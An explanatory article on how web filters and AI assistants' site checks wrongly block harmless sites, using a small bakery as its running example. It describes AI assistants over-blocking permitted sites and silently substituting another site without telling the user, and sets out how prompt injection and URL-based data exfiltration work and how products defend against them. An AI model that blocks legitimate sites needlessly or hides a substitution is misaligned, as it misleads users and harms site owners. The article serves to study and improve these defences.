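# Who bears the false positives when AI systems filter the web

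## How web filters work and what their mistakes cost

A web filter is software that checks a web page before a person opens it and warns about the page or blocks it if it looks dangerous. The usual dangers are phishing (a page that imitates a bank or a shop to collect passwords), malware (software built to harm a device) and scams. Filters run in browsers, mail services, office networks and messaging apps. They also run in AI assistants, meaning chatbots, AI browsers and agents that find, read or act on web pages for a user. Filters in assistants must also deal with prompt injection, text placed in a page to make the assistant follow the page's author instead of its user.

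All these filters mistakenly let some harmful pages through and block some harmless ones. A harmless site or page that a filter treats as harmful is a false positive.

Filtering of this kind began with email in the 1990s, when mail administrators started sharing blocklists (lists of addresses or domains to refuse). In the 2000s, browsers began showing a warning before opening listed sites. Platforms then began checking the links their users send one another. Snapchat, for example, checks shared links against Google's list, according to Digital Trends. AI assistants are the latest to adopt this filtering.

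The list that Snapchat uses comes from Safe Browsing, Google's service that lists dangerous sites and supplies the warnings in several browsers. According to Google's page for the service, it launched in 2005 to protect against phishing and added malware warnings in 2006. Google (2012) reported that it protected 600 million users through Chrome, Firefox and Safari. Google now says on the service's page that it covers over five billion devices every day and half of the world's online population. Google also applies the list to search results, links in Gmail and its own advertisements, and offers it free to other developers, so a single entry, right or wrong, takes effect in many places at once.

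### The parts of a web address

Suppose a bakery takes orders at shop.example.com/bread. In this address, com is the top-level domain, and the registry is the organisation that keeps the records of all names under it. The bakery obtained the domain example.com from a registrar, a company that sells registrations and passes them on to the registry. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates these names, counts over a thousand accredited registrars in its guide *Domain Name Industry*. The bakery can create subdomains such as "shop" without asking anyone, and /bread leads to one page. A web host, often a different company, supplies the server and its numerical address.

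A filter can use registration data to see how old a domain is, and a domain registered last week is more suspect than one registered ten years ago. The line between domain and subdomain is also a clue to who is responsible for a page, but an unreliable one. If example.com belonged to a website builder that gives every customer a subdomain, the bakery would share the domain with thousands of other sites and have no control over any of them. The RFC Editor's standard on domain-name terminology defines a "public suffix" as a domain under which third parties can register subdomains, and notes that nothing in the name itself marks it as one. A filter therefore needs an outside list to identify such domains.

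### From a click to a warning

Chrome is a useful example because Google publishes the protocol and researchers have analyzed the code. When someone clicks on a link to the bakery's page, Chrome first looks for the address in an allowlist, a list of addresses or domains that are let through or exempt from checks. Google's technical specification, *Real Time Mode*, describes this list as a cache of "likely-benign sites" on the device. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) examined Chrome's code in versions from 2019 to 2023 and found that the allowlist held thousands of popular websites. If the address is in the cache, Chrome doesn't query Google's server, but it still checks the address against a shorter list of threats stored on the device.

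The bakery's website is not popular, so its address is not in the cache. In Google's description of the process, reproduced by 9to5Google, an address missing from the cache "may be unsafe" and has to be checked in real time. This extra check has not harmed the bakery yet, but a famous shop's website would not have to go through it.

That test checks the address against a blocklist. Chrome breaks the address into several expressions, some covering the single page and others everything under the host or the domain, and computes a fingerprint of each, called a hash. It sends only the first four bytes of each hash, encrypted and through a relay run by another company, so that Google does not learn who is visiting what. The server returns the full hashes on its list that begin with those bytes, and Chrome warns only if one of them matches completely. A chance resemblance to another address is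 therefore very unlikely to hurt the bakery at this stage, but a wrong entry for its page or the domain it sits on can.

Blocklists are precise but slow. Pourmohamad and colleagues describe them as highly accurate, with few false positives. In April 2023 the team put harmless copies of phishing pages online without reporting them to Google. Of the undisguised copies, 10% were on the blocklist within an hour and 51% after seven days. According to Google (2024), most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes, while Chrome used to refresh its stored list only every 30 to 60 minutes. Google therefore moved the check to the server, where a new entry takes effect immediately, though someone still has to discover a site before it can be listed.

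To cover the gap, operators add a URL classifier, a trained model that uses a page's web address, and sometimes its content and registration data, to estimate whether the page is harmful. In the versions that Pourmohamad and colleagues analyzed, one model scored a page's address, wording and structure, and another compared its appearance with known targets of imitation. If any score passed its threshold, Chrome showed a warning and reported the page to Google, whose server could then add it to the blocklist that Firefox, Safari and Opera also use. For the model that read the page's text, the threshold began at 0.5, rose to about 0.9, fell to 0.2 and returned to 0.5. The scores also shifted with each new model, so an outsider cannot tell from the threshold alone how strict the filter was at any time.

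Google has since begun using a language model for the page check. *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the October 2026 version. Gemini, running on Google's servers, assesses which brand a page represents, what the page is for and how likely it is to be a scam. Safe Browsing combines this assessment with the domain's reputation and other signals to reach a verdict. Google says Chrome sends page text for this analysis only when a site already shows strong signs of a scam.

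This check serves people who have switched on Chrome's Enhanced Protection. Google explained in 2024 that the default mode checks addresses in real time only against sites that Safe Browsing has already confirmed as unsafe. Enhanced Protection also uses machine learning on unconfirmed sites, and Google gives a very recently created site as an example. The filter therefore has to rely most on inference when a site is new. Its results also affect people who have not opted in. In a post on Chrome's scam detection, Google says that it adds newly discovered dangerous sites to the blocklists for everyone.

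The filter then has to act on its verdict. Google's specification suggests a warning, a move to the spam folder or a request for extra confirmation. Chrome's site warning was long a full-page red screen. In October 2026 Google added a softer "suspicious site" warning for Enhanced Protection users, who numbered more than a billion at its last count, in 2025. Rijo (2026) observes in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* that resemblance to known malicious sites triggers the new warning, without a confirmed finding about the page itself. Google expects to show "a higher volume of protective warnings" as a result. An AI assistant can also leave the page out of its answer, in which case the user has no warning to click through.

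### Counting the mistakes

A test of this kind has four possible outcomes. The filter can block a harmful site (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative), and it can let a harmless site through (a true negative) or block it (a false positive). Three rates describe how often these outcomes occur, and people often confuse them.

- The base rate is the share of a group of sites that is harmful before any test is applied.
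- The false positive rate is the share of all harmless sites that the filter blocks.
- The false discovery rate is the share of blocked sites that are harmless.

In a hypothetical example with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, a filter checks 10,000 sites, 1% of which are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful sites and has a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
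| Harmful sites | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless sites | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The filter correctly allows 99% of the harmless sites, yet 99 of the 189 sites it blocks, or 52%, are harmless. This happens because there are so many more harmless sites that a small share of them outnumbers a large share of the harmful ones. *SOK*, a survey of phishing research by Das, Baki and colleagues (2019), lists this base-rate fallacy among the field's main challenges. In its example, 10% of cases are attacks and the classifier is 90% accurate, so only half of the cases it flags are attacks.

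In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of harmful sites that the filter catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *tb*).

If the base rate were 0.1% and the other values in the table stayed the same, the false discovery rate would rise to about 92%. At the original base rate, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.1% to bring the false discovery rate down to 10%.

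The two error rates matter to different people. A user who sees a warning cares about the false discovery rate, which is the chance that the warning is wrong. The bakery cares about the false positive rate among harmless sites like its own, which is the chance that such a site is blocked. The two rates can move in opposite directions. If half of 10,000 newly registered domains are harmful, a stricter filter that catches 90% of those and blocks 5% of the rest will block 4,500 harmful sites and 250 harmless ones. Only about 5% of its blocks are wrong, compared with 52% in the table. An operator who tracks only that share will see an improvement, even though each harmless site is now five times as likely to be blocked.

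Warnings are rare. Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* reports more than 10 billion addresses and files assessed every day and more than 3 million warnings, or roughly three warnings for every 10,000 checks. Even if all of those warnings were wrong, the false positive rate per check would be around 0.03%. That is some reassurance to users but much less to site owners, because the rate counts a popular site every time someone visits it and the bakery's site only a few times a day. If one warning in a hundred were wrong, there would still be about 30,000 wrong warnings a day.

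The published evidence covers missed attacks more than false positives. Pourmohamad and colleagues tested Chrome's classifier over several years, but only on phishing sites, and did not examine its false positive rate. Google says that Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer than the default mode does. According to Pogorelec, that figure comes from comparing the average number of warnings users see in each mode. A false warning raises that average as much as a correct one.

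### Who loses what

A filter's decision affects its operator, the user and the owner of the site. When the filter misses an attack, the user bears most of the damage, such as a stolen password, an emptied account or an infected computer. The operator loses some of the trust that makes people choose its product. Some site owners are harmed too, because a phishing page damages the reputation of the company it imitates.

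A wrong block distributes the losses differently. The user who wanted bread loses a minute finding another bakery, though the loss can be greater if the page was the only source for something the user needed. The operator sees almost no loss, because users who heed a wrong warning seldom find out that it was wrong and so have no reason to complain. If wrong warnings become frequent, people start to ignore warnings, which does hurt the operator, but the harm builds up slowly and no single blocked site accounts for much of it. The bakery loses orders from everyone whose browser uses the list, for as long as the entry stands, and its customers have seen its name under a notice about fraud.

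Das and colleagues point out that which of the two errors is worse depends on the user. For an expert, losing a legitimate email may be worse than receiving a phishing email, while for a beginner the reverse may be true. This distinction is sensible, but it covers only harm to the recipient and leaves out harm to the sender of the lost email.

Operators don't count site owners' losses because the owners are usually not their customers. The user chose the browser or pays for the assistant, but the site owner never agreed to the check, pays nothing for it and may not know it exists. Some owners buy advertising from Google, and all of them benefit when people feel safe clicking on links. But a wrong block harms a single site, which gets only a small share of that benefit. An operator that counts only its users' losses will accept more wrong blocks than one that also counts the owners' losses.

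Large sites have some protection against this. If a filter blocked a national retailer, thousands of users would notice within the hour and know the warning was wrong, and the operator would hear about it from its own customers. A small bakery has few visitors, and those who don't already know it have no reason to doubt the warning, so the bakery has to find the mistake itself. Google notifies the owners of sites that attackers have taken over and helps them fix the problem, and anyone can look up a site's status in its Transparency Report. Rijo notes that Google's announcement did not describe how an owner would learn of the new "suspicious" label or how Google would review a mistaken one.

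## Finding where an AI assistant can turn a site away

A browser checks a page when someone clicks a link to it, but someone using an AI assistant may only ask for a rye loaf by Saturday and let the assistant choose the bakery. The assistant searches, chooses which results to open, reads those pages, and perhaps fills in an order form. It can exclude a bakery at any of these steps, often before the customer has seen the bakery's name.

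The companies that make assistants describe many of these checks in help pages and engineering posts. These documents show directly how the designers intended the checks to work, but they contain very few error rates. The main exception is prompt injection detection, where researchers have measured false positives.

### Getting into the search results

An assistant that has to find a bakery depends on a search index. If a bakery's site is missing from the index, the assistant can't find it, and the user gets a list of other bakeries without being told that one is missing. The owner can at least search for the site and see that it isn't there. A removal can affect many small sites at once, as when Bing removed Neocities, a free host for personal websites.

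An assistant opens only a few sites, so it may never open a site that is indexed. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that Gemini chooses the sites for a task. The user approves a plan first, but has little reason to ask about a bakery that Gemini never considered. A low ranking is not a false positive, because nobody has treated the site as harmful, but an owner who gets no orders through assistants has to rule it out before blaming a filter.

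### OpenAI's link check

Once the assistant has an address, a rule may still stop it from requesting the page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes such a rule for ChatGPT. A web address can contain data, and websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. If an attacker tricks an assistant into requesting a web address that contains the user's email address, the attacker can read the email address in the log. The user may not notice, because an assistant can request a web address in the background, for example to load an image.

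OpenAI gives two reasons why letting an agent open only well-known sites is not enough to protect it. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an untrusted one. A rigid list of allowed sites would also produce frequent warnings and false alarms, because people use far more of the web than its most popular sites. OpenAI worries that these interruptions "can train people to click through prompts without thinking".

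OpenAI therefore checks whether a crawler has already recorded the exact address. The crawler is a program that discovers and records public pages, and it has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts. An address it has recorded existed independently of the user's conversation and is much less likely to contain that user's data, so the agent can load the page automatically. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning.

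The warning, titled "Check this link is safe", tells users that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation with another site. They can still open it. OpenAI advises users not to open the link if something looks off, and to ask the model for another source or a summary instead. A bakery can therefore lose a customer to another bakery even when the warning is visible.

The check passes any page whose address the crawler has recorded, whatever the site's reputation. It can therefore pass a phishing page and reject a new page on a famous museum's site. OpenAI says that a match does not make a page's content trustworthy. Small sites are still likely to fail more often, because crawlers find pages largely through links, and a bakery that opened this week may have none pointing to it. An older bakery can have the same trouble with a page for this weekend's menu, or with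 an order page whose address includes a date and a product, because the address must match exactly. An owner who blocks crawlers for other reasons, such as keeping text out of AI training, may also make a match less likely.

It is debatable whether such a refusal is a false positive. The system treats the address as unverified, which is fair for a page no crawler has seen. But if the agent goes elsewhere, the bakery loses the order, as it would if the system had called its page harmful. Anyone evaluating an assistant should count these refusals and report them separately from verdicts about harm. OpenAI's post gives no failure rate and describes no way for an owner to look up an address. Most failures should end once the crawler reaches the page, though that may be too late for a weekend menu.

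### Other rules about addresses

Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Chrome's agent may use a model-generated address only if the address is already known and public. Like OpenAI's similar rule, this one exists because an invented address could carry private information.

Anthropic offers developers a tool that lets its model Claude retrieve web pages. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can request only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results. This rule does not depend on a crawler, so a customer can satisfy it by pasting in the bakery's link, even if the site went up an hour ago.

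A site that people usually find through links on other pages may be worse off. Willison (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had stopped the tool from following links inside pages it had fetched. Under that restriction, Claude could read a village website that recommends the bakery but could not open the bakery's page from there. The Japanese documentation for a newer version of the tool, Anthropic's *web fetch tool*, lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source of addresses. The rule may differ between products, or one of the accounts may be out of date.

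Google's equivalent for developers gives new pages a better chance of being read. According to Google's *URL context*, the tool first looks for a page in a stored index and requests it live if it is missing, as a very new page might be. The same document later states that the tool does not fetch live versions of pages, so developers would need to test this. A moderation check can still reject the address, and the developer then receives the status "unsafe". The document does not explain which standards the check applies.

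Some refusals have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic's tool cannot read pages that a browser has to assemble with JavaScript, and it rejects addresses longer than 250 characters. A harmless site loses the visit either way, but its owner would fix a technical refusal by changing the site instead of appealing.

### Lists of permitted and forbidden sites

Microsoft began with a curated list of sites, an approach that OpenAI later argued against. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) sets out the rules for the experimental agent the company released for its Edge browser in October 2025. In the default "Balanced" mode, the agent could use listed sites freely but needed the user's approval for any other. In "Strict" mode, it needed approval for every site. Balanced mode did not block an unlisted bakery, but the bakery's customers had to give an approval that a listed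 competitor's customers did not. The post does not explain how Microsoft chose the sites.

Two blocklists also applied. SmartScreen, Microsoft's counterpart to Safe Browsing, blocks sites confirmed as scams, phishing or malware, and the agent cannot click past the block page. A separate global blocklist covers sites that Microsoft considers unsafe for its assistant, Copilot, to read, so a site that people can open normally in Edge may still be blocked for Copilot. Microsoft said it could block a newly confirmed threat through SmartScreen within minutes and update the global list within hours, but it did not say how long correcting a wrong entry would take.

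Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* describes the agent's three current settings. "Light" lets it act on most sites without asking. "Balanced", which Microsoft recommends, lets it work on "popular, commonly trusted websites" but requires approval for unfamiliar or less common ones. "Strict" requires approval everywhere. When Copilot asks, the user can allow the site once, allow it always or cancel. Microsoft advises people to choose "Always allow" only for sites they trust, and a customer who has just heard of the bakery has little basis for trust. Still, the customer sees the bakery's name and can let it through. The owner can also switch Edge to Balanced and see whether Copilot asks for approval.

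Edge blocks Copilot from high-risk sites, such as those with adult content or gambling, at every setting. Users can also add sites to allowlists and blocklists.

Workplace versions are stricter. According to Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot*, the assistant can browse only the sites that an administrator has allowed, so a site that nobody has considered is blocked by default. The administrator can switch on a ready-made list of sites commonly used for work and add others. A site that is both allowed and blocked stays blocked. Employees can see the permitted sites in Edge's settings, and Microsoft publishes its ready-made list, but the bakery cannot see what each customer has added. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* describes similar policies that let administrators allow and block sites.

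Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, blocks sites by category. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists adult sites and known sources of pirated content as blocked, and says Claude asks permission before opening financial sites. But Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* lists banking, other financial services, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories blocked by default. A small credit union cannot tell from these two pages whether Claude will block its site or ask permission first.

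A new bakery's site should fall outside all these categories, unless Anthropic or a supplier has misclassified it. Anthropic asks readers to report sites that the blocked categories have missed, but doesn't ask them to report sites included by mistake. It suggests that users who cannot open a site check the site's permissions, the blocked categories and any restriction by an employer. A site owner needs a paid plan to try the extension. Even when a site isn't blocked, the safety guidance advises users to avoid unfamiliar websites, which for most people include nearly every small business they have not used before.

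Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, checks the hostname of each address (shop.example.com, for the bakery) against another list. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sends only the hostname to Anthropic and stores the answer for five minutes. The list contains only sites to refuse, so an unknown site should pass. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) shows that the service answered a query about a single domain by stating whether Claude Code could fetch it. This gave site owners more information than most of these checks do, but the answer included no reason, and the article describes the exact rules as opaque.

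### Relevance to the task

An assistant can also turn away a safe site because it seems unrelated to the user's request. Hidden instructions often send an agent to an unrelated site, so an unexpected destination is a useful warning sign. Edge uses a second model to detect such detours and prompts the user to choose whether to continue. Microsoft's example shows a prompt about Wikipedia, so even a famous site can trigger one.

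Chrome's agent needs approval from a separate model before it goes to a new site. Parker explains that this model receives information about the proposed action but none of the untrusted page content, which prevents a hostile page from influencing it directly. But a bakery's page also can't be used to show that the bakery is relevant, so a bakery called Smith & Daughters may be less likely to be approved than one with "bread" in its name.

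If the model rejects a step, the agent receives feedback and makes a new plan. It can return control to the user after repeated failures, but after a single rejection it may just try a different site. The user can follow the agent's steps in a work log, but would have to watch closely to wonder why it skipped a shop.

Refusals can also affect only part of a page. Many small shops use an order form supplied by another company, which appears in a frame with its own address. In the design that Parker describes, Chrome hides a frame from the model if it classifies the frame's source as unrelated to the task. If Chrome misclassified the supplier, the agent could read about the shop's products but not order them. Google began with a simpler version of these limits and said it would adjust them to reduce unnecessary friction.

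### Classifiers that look for hidden instructions

A page that gets this far still has to pass a prompt-injection classifier, a model that estimates whether a page contains instructions meant to divert the assistant. Ordinary pages also contain instructions. The bakery may tell visitors to add a loaf to the basket, ignore last week's prices or phone before noon, and the classifier has to distinguish these instructions from an attack. At this stage, the page's wording matters more than whether the site is new.

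A flag has different consequences in different products. Parker says Chrome's classifier checks every page the agent sees and prevents actions based on content it judges to be an attack. Claude in Chrome uses one classifier for incoming content and another for Claude's proposed actions. A flag there blocks the action or pauses it for the user's approval. Edge uses a Microsoft service called Prompt Shields to analyze page data. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser, released a detector called BrowseSafe in 2025. TechDefused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing* reports that BrowseSafe scans raw web content before the agent can use it.

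Companies usually advertise how many attacks they stop. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports a 91% detection rate for Perplexity, and Anthropic reports that attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time in its internal tests of Claude in Chrome. Neither figure measures how many harmless pages the defence blocks.

The best evidence on that comes from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Perplexity and two universities. It tests detectors on pairs of pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. Most of the injections came from real websites, and a language model rewrote the surrounding text to remove private information. Because both pages in a pair have the same subject and layout, a detector cannot succeed by learning which kinds of page tend to contain attacks. The test used 9,175 pairs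 in three text formats: the page's HTML code, a simplified version called Markdown, and the accessibility tree, an outline that browsers also provide to screen readers.

The team gave general-purpose models a standard prompt asking them to identify the injections. It also trained a small dedicated detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on other pairs from the collection. The ranges below cover the three formats. Accuracy is the share of all pages, clean and attacked, that the detector classified correctly.

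| Detector | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4–7.4% | 93.1–98.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.8–4.8% | 86.3–88.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, answered pages only | 6.5–8.8% | 90.2–92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, refusals counted as flags | 20.4–23.9% | 84.7–86.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.8–15.1% | 90.8–91.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5–22.7% | 87.7–90.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.1–21.2% | 88.0–88.9% |
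| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.0–27.6% | 85.8–88.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9–71.1% | 62.9–65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4–6.5% | 54.5–54.8% |

An operator who went by accuracy would choose GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5, even though GPT-6 Astra wrongly flags about three to four times as many clean pages. Going by false positive rate alone would be no better, because Llama 3.1 8B flags few clean pages only by missing most attacks.

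In the two rows for Claude Fable 5.1, the model declined to classify between a quarter and a third of the pages. Its false positive rate is below 9% if the tester leaves out those refusals and above 20% if the tester counts them. The higher rate applies to site owners if a refusal stops the assistant from using the page.

The false positive rate also depends on the format the assistant reads. BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean pages in HTML and 7.4% of the same pages in Markdown. Site owners can't control which format an assistant reads and usually can't find out.

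These rates do not apply directly to products. The general-purpose models were following a test prompt, so GPT-6 Astra's 14% is not the rate at which ChatGPT rejects pages, and the study did not test the classifiers inside Chrome or Claude in Chrome. The clean pages are also not a random sample of the web, because they are rewritten copies of pages on which injections had appeared. An ordinary bakery's page might be rejected more or less often, and results might also differ for pages in other languages. BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it was trained on similar material.

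Attacks are also far rarer in real traffic than in a test where half the pages contain one. At its best, BrowseSafe-Guard flags 1.35% of clean pages, and its accuracy implies that it catches about 98% of attacks. If one page in a thousand contained an injection, the formula in the previous section implies that 93% of its flags would still be wrong.

Chen and colleagues also studied about 603,000 pages that a classifier in a deployed browser agent flagged between September 2025 and September 2026. They added a sample of pages that matched suspicious phrases and removed duplicates, which left about 1.09 million pages. Three language models then judged each page twice, and the researchers kept only the 5.3% of pages that received at least four of six votes for containing an injection.

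That share covers the whole pool, including pages that only the phrase search had found, so it is not the classifier's success rate. The vote confirmed at most about 11% of the pages the classifier flagged, a figure that assumes all 58,036 confirmed pages and all the duplicates came from the classifier. Some of the rest may have contained real attacks that the judging models missed, and the paper does not report how many of the flagged pages the agent refused to use. An error rate this high can be reasonable in an early screen that passes suspicious pages on for closer inspection, but an operator that blocked pages on the same signal would turn away mostly harmless ones.

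### Ratings of publishers

An assistant could also favour or exclude sites based on a rating of the publisher's reliability, such as the scores NewsGuard gives news sites. The OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic documents discussed here do not list such ratings among the companies' checks. Edge's "commonly trusted" websites come closest, but Microsoft names no outside rater and does not say that it assesses the quality of the sites' reporting.

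A publisher that complains about a low rating is disputing an editorial judgement, while the bakery is disputing a claim that its page is dangerous. An operator that used both kinds of signal would need to record which one caused a refusal and set a rule for the many small publishers that no one has rated.

### When the assistant uses another source

A browser's warning page interrupts someone trying to visit a particular site and names that site, so a regular customer who sees it may phone the bakery. The owner can then check the site's status with Safe Browsing and start getting the entry corrected.

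An assistant can silently replace the bakery with another one and still complete the task. This follows from how several of these systems handle a refusal. OpenAI's link check can instruct the agent to try a different website. Chrome's agent makes a new plan after a rejection. When Anthropic's fetch tool cannot retrieve a page, the API reports the overall request as successful and puts an error code in the result. Anthropic says Claude reads the error and continues. Claude may mention the failure in its answer, but this process doesn't guarantee it.

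The customer then has bread, so they have no reason to complain. The operator may record the task as completed, and measuring user satisfaction would not reveal the mistake. The change would be easier to spot if the customer had asked for that bakery by name. People who ask for any good bakery nearby cannot notice the absence of one they have never heard of, so substitution is hardest to detect when it affects the businesses that most need new customers.

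The owner's records are little help. The bakery's server logs nothing if the assistant rejects an address before requesting it, and if a classifier rejects the page after reading it, the visit can look ordinary in the log. Chrome's browsing history marks the sites that Gemini has visited, but that record belongs to the user and leaves out sites that Gemini never opened.

Developers can see more, though their information is incomplete. Anthropic's newer documentation lists separate error codes for an address that has not appeared in the conversation and an address that the rules block. The second code covers several causes, including the developer's own domain rules, an organization's settings and robots.txt, a file in which site owners tell crawlers which pages to avoid. A site's owner might therefore have caused the refusal without knowing it. A developer who logs these codes and the site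 that the assistant used instead can at least count substitutions and investigate the sites that are replaced most often.

When an assistant silently substitutes another site, the bakery loses an order but keeps its reputation, whereas a warning page would suggest to customers that its site may be dangerous. But a visible mistake is much more likely to be corrected. An assistant could get most of both benefits by naming the page it couldn't open and saying that it used another, without suggesting that the first was harmful.

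A site owner can narrow down the cause by asking an assistant for a page first by its exact address and then by a description. If the assistant opens the page from the address but never finds it from a description, the problem probably lies in search or in the assistant's choice of results. If it fails with the address too, one of the later checks is more likely the cause. The table follows the order of a typical request, although products differ and some checks run at the same time.

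| Refusal point | A site the system has never seen | Does the user find out? | Can the owner find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | Does not appear | No | Yes, by searching for the site |
| OpenAI's link check | Fails until the crawler has recorded the exact address | Sometimes, through a warning | By testing; OpenAI describes no lookup |
| Chrome's rule for addresses the model generates | Fails unless the address is known and public | Not necessarily | By testing |
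| Anthropic's fetch tool | Passes if the user or a search supplied the address | If Claude or the developer mentions it | Through a developer who sees the error code |
| Gemini's URL tool | Live request, then a moderation check | If the developer passes on the status | Through a developer who sees the status |
| Edge's Balanced mode | Needs the user's approval | Yes | By testing |
| An employer's allowlist | Stays closed until an administrator adds it | Employees can view Edge's list | Not directly |
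| Blocked categories and assistants' own blocklists | Passes unless the operator has listed it | Often without a clear reason | Mostly by testing; Claude Code's service has answered queries about single domains |
| SmartScreen and Safe Browsing | Passes unless listed or suspicious | Usually, through a warning or block page | Yes for Safe Browsing's list, through a public lookup |
| Relevance checks | Depends on its apparent fit with the task | Edge asks; Chrome may first make a new plan | Not directly |
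| Prompt-injection classifiers | Depends on the page's text | Sometimes, if the assistant pauses | Not from the server log |

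## Measuring how many harmless sites are blocked, and whose

A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless sites that it blocks. Nobody has a list of all harmless sites, and an operator that knew which of its blocks were wrong would already have lifted them. The rate therefore has to be estimated from a sample of sites.

An operator can count the complaints it receives, audit a random sample of sites, or test the filter on matched items, which differ in only one feature. Complaints take little effort to collect and come from real use, but they cover only mistakes that someone noticed and reported. A random sample can reveal unnoticed mistakes, but it has to be large, and someone has to decide which of its sites are harmless. Matched items can show whether a feature such as a site's language makes a block more likely, but they don't show how common wrong blocks are on the web as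 a whole.

### Counting complaints

The first large study of such complaints is *Indicator of Benignity* by Liu, Sun and colleagues, presented at a security conference in February 2026. It covers a security vendor that mostly serves companies and other organizations. The paper does not name the vendor, but three of the five authors work at Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls.

Each day, the vendor's detectors examine about seven billion domain-name lookups and flag an average of 1.6 million new names as malicious. The vendor checks these names against its allowlists, which include top lists (public rankings of the most visited domains), the domains its own customers visit most, and well-known internet services. The firewalls of more than 65,000 organizations use the resulting blocklist. Anyone at these organizations who thinks a block is wrong can fill in a form on the vendor's website,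 and one of the researchers behind the detectors reviews the case.

The form asks for the domain, its current category and a better category, with an optional comment. The researcher rejects the complaint if reliable evidence of harm still holds. If there is none, but there is evidence of legitimate use from the user or the web, the researcher accepts the complaint and the vendor unblocks the domain. The remaining cases require judgement.

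From 2019 to 2024 the vendor received 123,491 complaints and accepted 121,073 (98%). The reviewers did not necessarily prove all of those sites harmless. The vendor had not kept the reviewers' reasons, so Liu and colleagues looked for evidence again and found possible signs of legitimate use, either online or in the user's comment, for about 59% of the accepted complaints.

Of the names that users reported, 97.7% drew only one complaint. The vendor therefore can't wait for several people to report a site before reviewing it, and reviewing one complaint seldom resolves another. Most of the names with repeated complaints belonged to security tools that both attackers and defenders use, and the vendor usually keeps those on its blocklist.

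Complaints also arrive late. Users sent about 10% of them within a week of the detection and 23% within 30 days. Half came after more than 120 days, so an operator that judges a new detector after a month will miss most of the complaints. Liu and colleagues recommend waiting more than four months before judging it. A bakery wrongly blocked for that long could lose a whole season's orders from the organizations that use the list.

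### What a complaint rate can show

The vendor's detectors for malicious websites look for things like phishing pages and harmful code, so they are the closest to the filters in browsers and AI assistants. They flag about 260,000 new names a day. At that rate, they would have flagged about 570 million names over the six years. The vendor accepted 86,401 complaints about them, or roughly 1.5 for every 10,000 names flagged. The table shows the same calculation for three other kinds of detector.

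| What the detector looks for | Accepted complaints, 2019–2024 | New detections per day | Accepted complaints per 10,000 detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious websites | 86,401 | 260,000 | 1.5 |
| General signs of a malicious domain | 8,154 | 5,000 | 7.4 |
| Names that imitate a known brand | 810 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| Names that malware generates in bulk | 1,114 | 11 million | 0.0005 |

These rates are approximate, partly because the vendor has had its full range of detectors only since 2022. If it flagged fewer names in the earlier years, the true complaint rates are higher.

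The detectors that look for general signs of malice drew about five times as many accepted complaints per detection as the website detectors. This supports Liu and colleagues' advice to combine several specialized detectors. The tiny complaint rate for malware-generated domain names is weaker evidence of accuracy, because most of those names are unregistered and so have no owners or visitors to complain.

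The 1.5 in 10,000 should be read as a minimum for the false discovery rate, the share of blocked sites that are harmless, because some users never notice a wrong block and others add the site to their own organization's allowlist without telling the vendor. When the same team searched the web for evidence that newly flagged sites were legitimate, it confirmed 4,338 false positives among 15.1 million detections in two months, or about 2.9 in 10,000.

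The complaint rate differs from a false positive rate because it divides by the number of names flagged instead of the number of harmless sites checked. Liu and colleagues do not report how many harmless sites the vendor's customers visited, so the false positive rate cannot be calculated from the complaints. If they visited 10 million over the six years, 86,401 wrong blocks would give a false positive rate of about 0.9%. If they visited 100 million, the rate would be about 0.09%.

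Complaint data also leave out most of the people who lose business. The complaints came mainly from IT and security staff at the vendor's customers. The bakery appears in the data only if an employee at one of those organizations tries to visit its site, decides the block is wrong, and reports it or persuades a colleague to do so. The bakery is probably not a customer of the vendor and may never learn about the block. Users claimed to own the domain in only 8,034 complaints, or 6.5%.

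To protect privacy, the team did not link complaints to the people who sent them, so it could not compare regions or demographic groups. A low number of complaints from one country could mean that the filter makes few mistakes there or that the vendor has few customers there.

These figures apply to AI assistants only by analogy. An assistant can substitute another site without telling the user, so its operator would probably receive fewer complaints for the same number of mistakes.

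### Small businesses and hacked sites

Liu and colleagues looked further into the complaints about the website detectors and found that most of the reported sites belonged to small businesses. These businesses often lack strong security, and attackers had hacked many of their sites. Those sites were harmful when the vendor flagged them but were clean by the time a user complained.

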